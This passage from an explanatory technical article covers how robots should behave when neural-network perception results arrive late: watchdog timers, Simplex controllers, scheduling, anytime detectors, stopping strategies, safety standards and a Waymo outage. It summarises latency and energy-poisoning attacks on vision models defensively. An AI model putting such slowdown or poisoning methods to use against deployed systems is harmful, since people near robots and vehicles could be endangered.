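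These results are weak evidence for robots. The researchers intended the networks for wearable devices but timed them on a desktop PC, and some energy readings were so small that the measuring tool recorded zero. An ordinary GPU also tends to multiply by zero weights as it does by any others, so the larger benefit of weight pruning is hard to explain. Clean models also used fewer resources after pruning. Gu and colleagues put the fall in energy overhead at about 4-fold to 1.3-fold, but these figures do not appear in the text of the study.

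Retraining can also reverse the poisoning by rewarding zeros instead of penalising them. Cinà and colleagues tried this on five poisoned image classifiers. In the best case, energy use fell from 97.8% to 56.4% of what the chip would need without skipping zeros, and accuracy hardly changed. In the worst, it fell only from 95.6% to 91.2%, and accuracy dropped by 2.9 percentage points. The repair took about as much computation as training a new model, so they advise discarding the poisoned one. A company that outsourced training because it lacked the computers would have to outsource the replacement too, preferably to a different provider.

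## What the robot does when a result is late

A cap or a time limit can end a computation while the robot is still moving, so its designer has to decide in advance what the motors do without a new result. This behaviour, called the fallback, determines whether a latency attack leads to a collision, a pause or nothing noticeable.

### Noticing that a result is late

A watchdog timer is a counter that runs down toward zero, and a working program resets it in every cycle. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and triggers a restart or a fallback.

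A watchdog timer can miss a latency attack if the wrong program resets it. For example, a motor-control loop might run 1,000 times a second and reset the timer each time, while the detector spends two seconds on one image. The timer never runs out, and the motors keep following an old plan.

Commands can also expire. The standard ROS 2 controller for robots with two driven wheels brakes by default if it receives no new speed command for half a second. Franka's arms extrapolate the movement when a command is missing and stop after 20 in a row are missing.

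These limits check when a command arrived but not how old its data is, so a planner can meet them by sending 50 new commands a second, all computed from the same two-second-old image. Each command must therefore carry the time the camera took the image, and every stage has to pass that time on unchanged. If the warehouse robot from the stopping-distance table brakes once its data is half a second old, it needs at most 1.5 metres to stop for a person who steps out just after the camera takes an image.

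### A simple controller in reserve

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a design that lets factories change their control software without stopping production. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple and trusted one stands by, and a monitor selects which one is in control. In a demonstration, visitors could insert bugs into the software that balanced an upright pendulum, and the simple controller kept performance from falling below the level it could achieve alone.

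The monitor, or decision module, has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test in which the module works out what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple one then took over. For a robot driving towards an obstacle, the stopping distance therefore includes the distance travelled between checks. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the warehouse robot switches at 0.9 metres. If nothing is that close, a late result does not yet require a switch. The module must get the distance from a sensor that the attack cannot slow, such as a laser scanner with its own simple software, because relying on the overloaded detector would make the switch late too.

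*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of Simplex on a real quadcopter with a Raspberry Pi 3. The complex controller ran on its own processor core and normally sent 400 motor commands a second. The simple controller took over if the gap between commands grew too long or the drone tilted too far from its intended angle.

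When the researchers shut down the complex controller in flight, the missing commands triggered the switch to the simple one. When they flooded the link between the two controllers with messages, the drone flew in widening circles until the tilt rule triggered the switch. A third attack crashed the drone by saturating the shared memory. The drone survived the same attack once the researchers limited each core's memory traffic. In these tests, the drone was only holding its position indoors while external cameras tracked its location, and the simple controller could not avoid obstacles.

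*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* states that Simplex is safe only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly, and the crash illustrates this condition. *S3A* (2012) moves both to a separate chip, which protects them from malware on the main computer and should also protect them if a neural network overloads that computer.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposed Simplex as the safeguard for robots with foundation models, on the grounds that testing before deployment cannot anticipate everything. The simple controller is harder to build for some robots than for others. It may only have to brake and hold still if the robot is an arm bolted to the floor, but it has to keep a walking robot upright, which is itself a complex task.

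### Reserving time for the task that must run

A simple controller on a shared processor also needs a guaranteed turn. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, started from the observation that engineers use larger estimates of a program's longest running time when a mistake would be more serious. For ordinary software they may take the longest time seen in tests, while for flight-critical software they add special tests and analysis. Vestal therefore gave each task several estimates, one per level of assurance. This became known as mixed-criticality scheduling. The longest response time $R_i$ of task $i$ is the smallest solution of

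$$R_i = \sum_{j} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j(L_i)$$

The sum covers task $i$ and every task with higher priority. $T_j$ is the time between runs of task $j$, the brackets mean rounding up, and $C_j(L_i)$ is the running time of task $j$, estimated with the confidence that task $i$ requires.

Vestal's example, with its numbers scaled up, can describe a robot with two tasks. A detector must run every 40 milliseconds. It took at most 20 in tests, but a cautious estimate of its longest run time is 40. An emergency-braking check must run every 80 milliseconds and needs 20. The usual rule gives priority to the task with the shorter deadline, so the detector runs first. If it takes 40 milliseconds every time, the braking check never runs. If the braking check has priority instead, it finishes within 20 milliseconds even when an attack slows the detector. The detector still meets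 its deadline if it takes its usual 20 milliseconds, though an attack can make it late.

Aircraft software also gives each task a time budget, and a task that uses it up has to wait. Vestal found that the budgets in three sets of avionics tasks averaged 21 to 72% above the longest measured times. The new methods Vestal tested left more room for additional work, although he called the evaluation suggestive rather than conclusive.

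The analysis covers one processor on which the scheduler can interrupt any task. Work on a GPU is harder to interrupt, and the formula ignores competition for memory. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, also object that researchers use "criticality" for several different things. This matters for a robot's detector, whose running time is uncertain but whose results may be essential. Some later versions of Vestal's model drop less critical tasks when another overruns, so a designer who ranked the detector low because its timing is uncertain could leave the robot without detections.

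### An answer ready at every moment

Anytime algorithms avoid the choice between a late answer and none. They produce a rough answer quickly and improve it until the software interrupts them. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problem of dividing time among several such algorithms. The same problem arises when a detector, a tracker and a planner share a deadline.

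Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)*, applied the idea to an object detector. They added up to 15 intermediate outputs to small and medium versions of YOLOv9, which looks for objects at three image scales. In the original layer order, the network has features from all three scales only after about a third of its computation. They rearranged the layers to produce a usable answer earlier, which slightly lowers final accuracy. In their example images, the detector found more objects after 5 milliseconds than after 3, and more still when it ran to the end.

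Unlike the early-exit networks that DeepSloth attacks, AnytimeYOLO stops at a time limit, so an image cannot make the network run longer. An attacker could still try to make the early answers worse. The time limit must also cover non-maximum suppression, because thousands of phantom boxes could otherwise delay the result after the network has stopped.

Kuhse and colleagues note that any model is trivially an anytime model if the software returns a default value until the real answer is ready. For a detector, an empty list would be a dangerous default, because the planner could treat it as an empty road. An unfinished result therefore needs a label that distinguishes "not finished" from "nothing found". The researchers also warn that deployment still takes considerable effort, partly because common software frameworks offer little support for interrupting a network.

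### Hold, extrapolate, slow down or stop

If no usable result arrives in time, the robot can repeat its last command, extrapolate from old data, slow down or stop. The best choice depends on the machine.

| Machine | Hold the last command | Extrapolate | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with a payload | Safe for a position, risky for a speed | Works briefly on a smooth path | Usually safe | Usually safe, but may drop the load or trap a person |
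| Hovering drone | Safe for "stay here", not for fixed motor power | Position estimate drifts | Safe while the battery lasts | Must keep flying |
| Legged robot | May fall if its joints freeze | Can finish a planned step | Depends on the gait | Must first reach a stable stance |
| Car in traffic | Ignores anything that has changed | Works for a fraction of a second | Often the best first response | May be hit from behind or block the road |

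The error in an extrapolated position grows quickly. If software assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed, but that car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the predicted position is wrong by $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 7t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds. That is 3.5 centimetres after 0.1 seconds and 3.5 metres after one second.

A robot arm can cause harm if it stops the wrong way. Cutting the power engages the joint brakes, but a gripper that needs power to hold on may release its load. Braking with the power on avoids this. An arm that freezes while pressing a person against a table keeps pressing, so it may have to back away instead.

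A drone that cuts its motors 10 metres up hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 14 metres a second. When a result is late, a drone therefore has to hover or land, and it needs a position estimate to hover in one place. If that estimate comes from the overloaded camera software, the drone may drift into a wall.

A legged robot can fall even faster than it can restart its software. Suppose a humanoid freezes when its centre of mass, at height $h$, is a distance $x_0$ beyond the edge of its foot. In a simple pendulum model, that distance grows as

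$$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a height of 0.9 metres, 2 centimetres become 3 after 0.3 seconds and 27 after one second. The balance controller must therefore keep running on its own sensors when the vision software is late.

Some machines cannot stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

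### What the safety standards require

Industrial standards treat both the response time and the way a machine stops as part of safety. The separation distance in ISO 10218 includes the reaction time, and IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop: cutting power immediately, braking and then cutting power, and braking with the power left on. ISO 13849-1 grades safety controls by their probability of a dangerous failure. At level d, a common requirement for robots, that probability must be below one in a million per hour. Such a rate can describe failures caused by ageing components, but not those an attacker can cause at will.

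For cars, ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and a possible hazard. The car has to detect and handle the fault within that time. The standard also lists blocked execution and wrongly allocated processor time among the ways one program can disturb another. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that is too slow in a crowd. It does not cover deliberate attacks, which it leaves to security standards. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to make a safe stop if the driver does not take over.

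Security rules cover attacks in general terms. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cyber risks, and its list of threats includes flooding a vehicle's systems with junk data. The list does not include slowing a system down with one normal-looking image, although a thorough risk assessment should. The EU's AI Act mentions inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", which fits a wrong answer better than a correct but late one. A manufacturer could therefore follow all these rules without timing its robot on inputs designed to slow it down.

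### The safe stop as a target

If a robot's fallback is to stop, an attacker can stop it by triggering the fallback. Gu and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that refuse to act when they cannot verify a model's answer, where an attacker can keep triggering the refusal. An attacker can exploit a language-controlled robot in a similar way with false safety warnings.

The threshold determines how much delay the attacker needs to make the robot stop. If a pipeline normally takes 20 milliseconds, the attacker must slow it by 1.65 times when the threshold is 33 milliseconds and by 20 times when it is 400. In *TrackFlood*, the standard attack slowed pipelines with ByteTrack by at most 1.47 times, so a watchdog set just above the usual running time would have stopped the robot over a harmless delay. A threshold based on the distance to the nearest obstacle gives the attacker less power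 than one based on the camera's frame rate.

How the robot recovers matters as much. If a person needs five minutes to restart it, an attacker can keep it out of service by causing one late result every five minutes. Automatic recovery shortens each interruption. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module can return control once the system is safe and stable. But if the robot recovers after a single on-time result, an attacker can make it switch back and forth. Requiring several seconds of on-time results prevents this, but it also lengthens the interruption from each successful attack.

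A safe stop is still better than a collision. Gu and colleagues note that with a safe stop, the delays behind SlowTrack's 95% crash rate would cause a loss of service instead of crashes. Stopping mainly helps an attacker when one pattern or message can stop many robots, or when a stopped robot is dangerous.

A robot can avoid some unnecessary stops by reducing its speed as latency rises. If the path is clear for a distance $d$ and the full reaction time is $L$, the highest safe speed is

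$$v = a\left(\sqrt{L^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - L\right)$$

For long delays, this speed is close to $d/L$, so doubling the delay roughly halves it. The table uses the same braking rates as before.

| Reaction time | Warehouse robot, 2 m clear | Car, 20 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.3 m/s | 58 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 1.8 m/s | 49 km/h |
| 1.1 s | 1.3 m/s | 39 km/h |
| 3.2 s | 0.6 m/s | 20 km/h |

With a delay of 3.2 seconds, a warehouse robot that normally drives at 1.5 metres a second would slow by about 60%. It would keep working, but the attack would still reduce its output. A car slowed to 20 km/h on a motorway would be a hazard.

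The rule also fails if the robot times only completed computations. When an attack begins, the last completed result was fast, and the slow one has not finished yet. The robot should instead use the age of its newest result, which keeps rising while it waits. The robot also needs a reliable value for $d$. A detector that has lost a pedestrian among phantom objects may report a clear path, and then no calculation based on latency can make the speed safe.

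### An overloaded fallback in San Francisco

A cautious fallback can fail without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

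Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

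Waymo gives no figures for the requests or the waiting times, but an example shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose a team can answer 80 requests a minute and normally receives 40. If the rate rises to 100, only 25% above capacity, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front.

The GateDrain attack deliberately produced a similar effect. It only about doubled the demand on the server, but when the server was near capacity, the time within which 99% of ordinary requests finished rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8. A shared service that robots use as a fallback therefore needs enough capacity to handle requests from all of them at once.

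Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, according to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society. That is hard if the operator treats each car separately. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet. Its cars would receive information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a check the company once considered necessary.

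### Attacks on robots in service

The latency attacks in the research literature are demonstrations on recorded data, in simulators or on the researchers' own equipment. None of the attack papers cited above reports an attack on a robot in commercial service, but these papers are not incident records, so such an attack could still have happened.

An operator might not recognise an attack, because a robot that logs only "perception timeout" before it stops would record a software fault in the same way. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the original images, the time each stage took and the number of boxes, tracks or tokens it processed.
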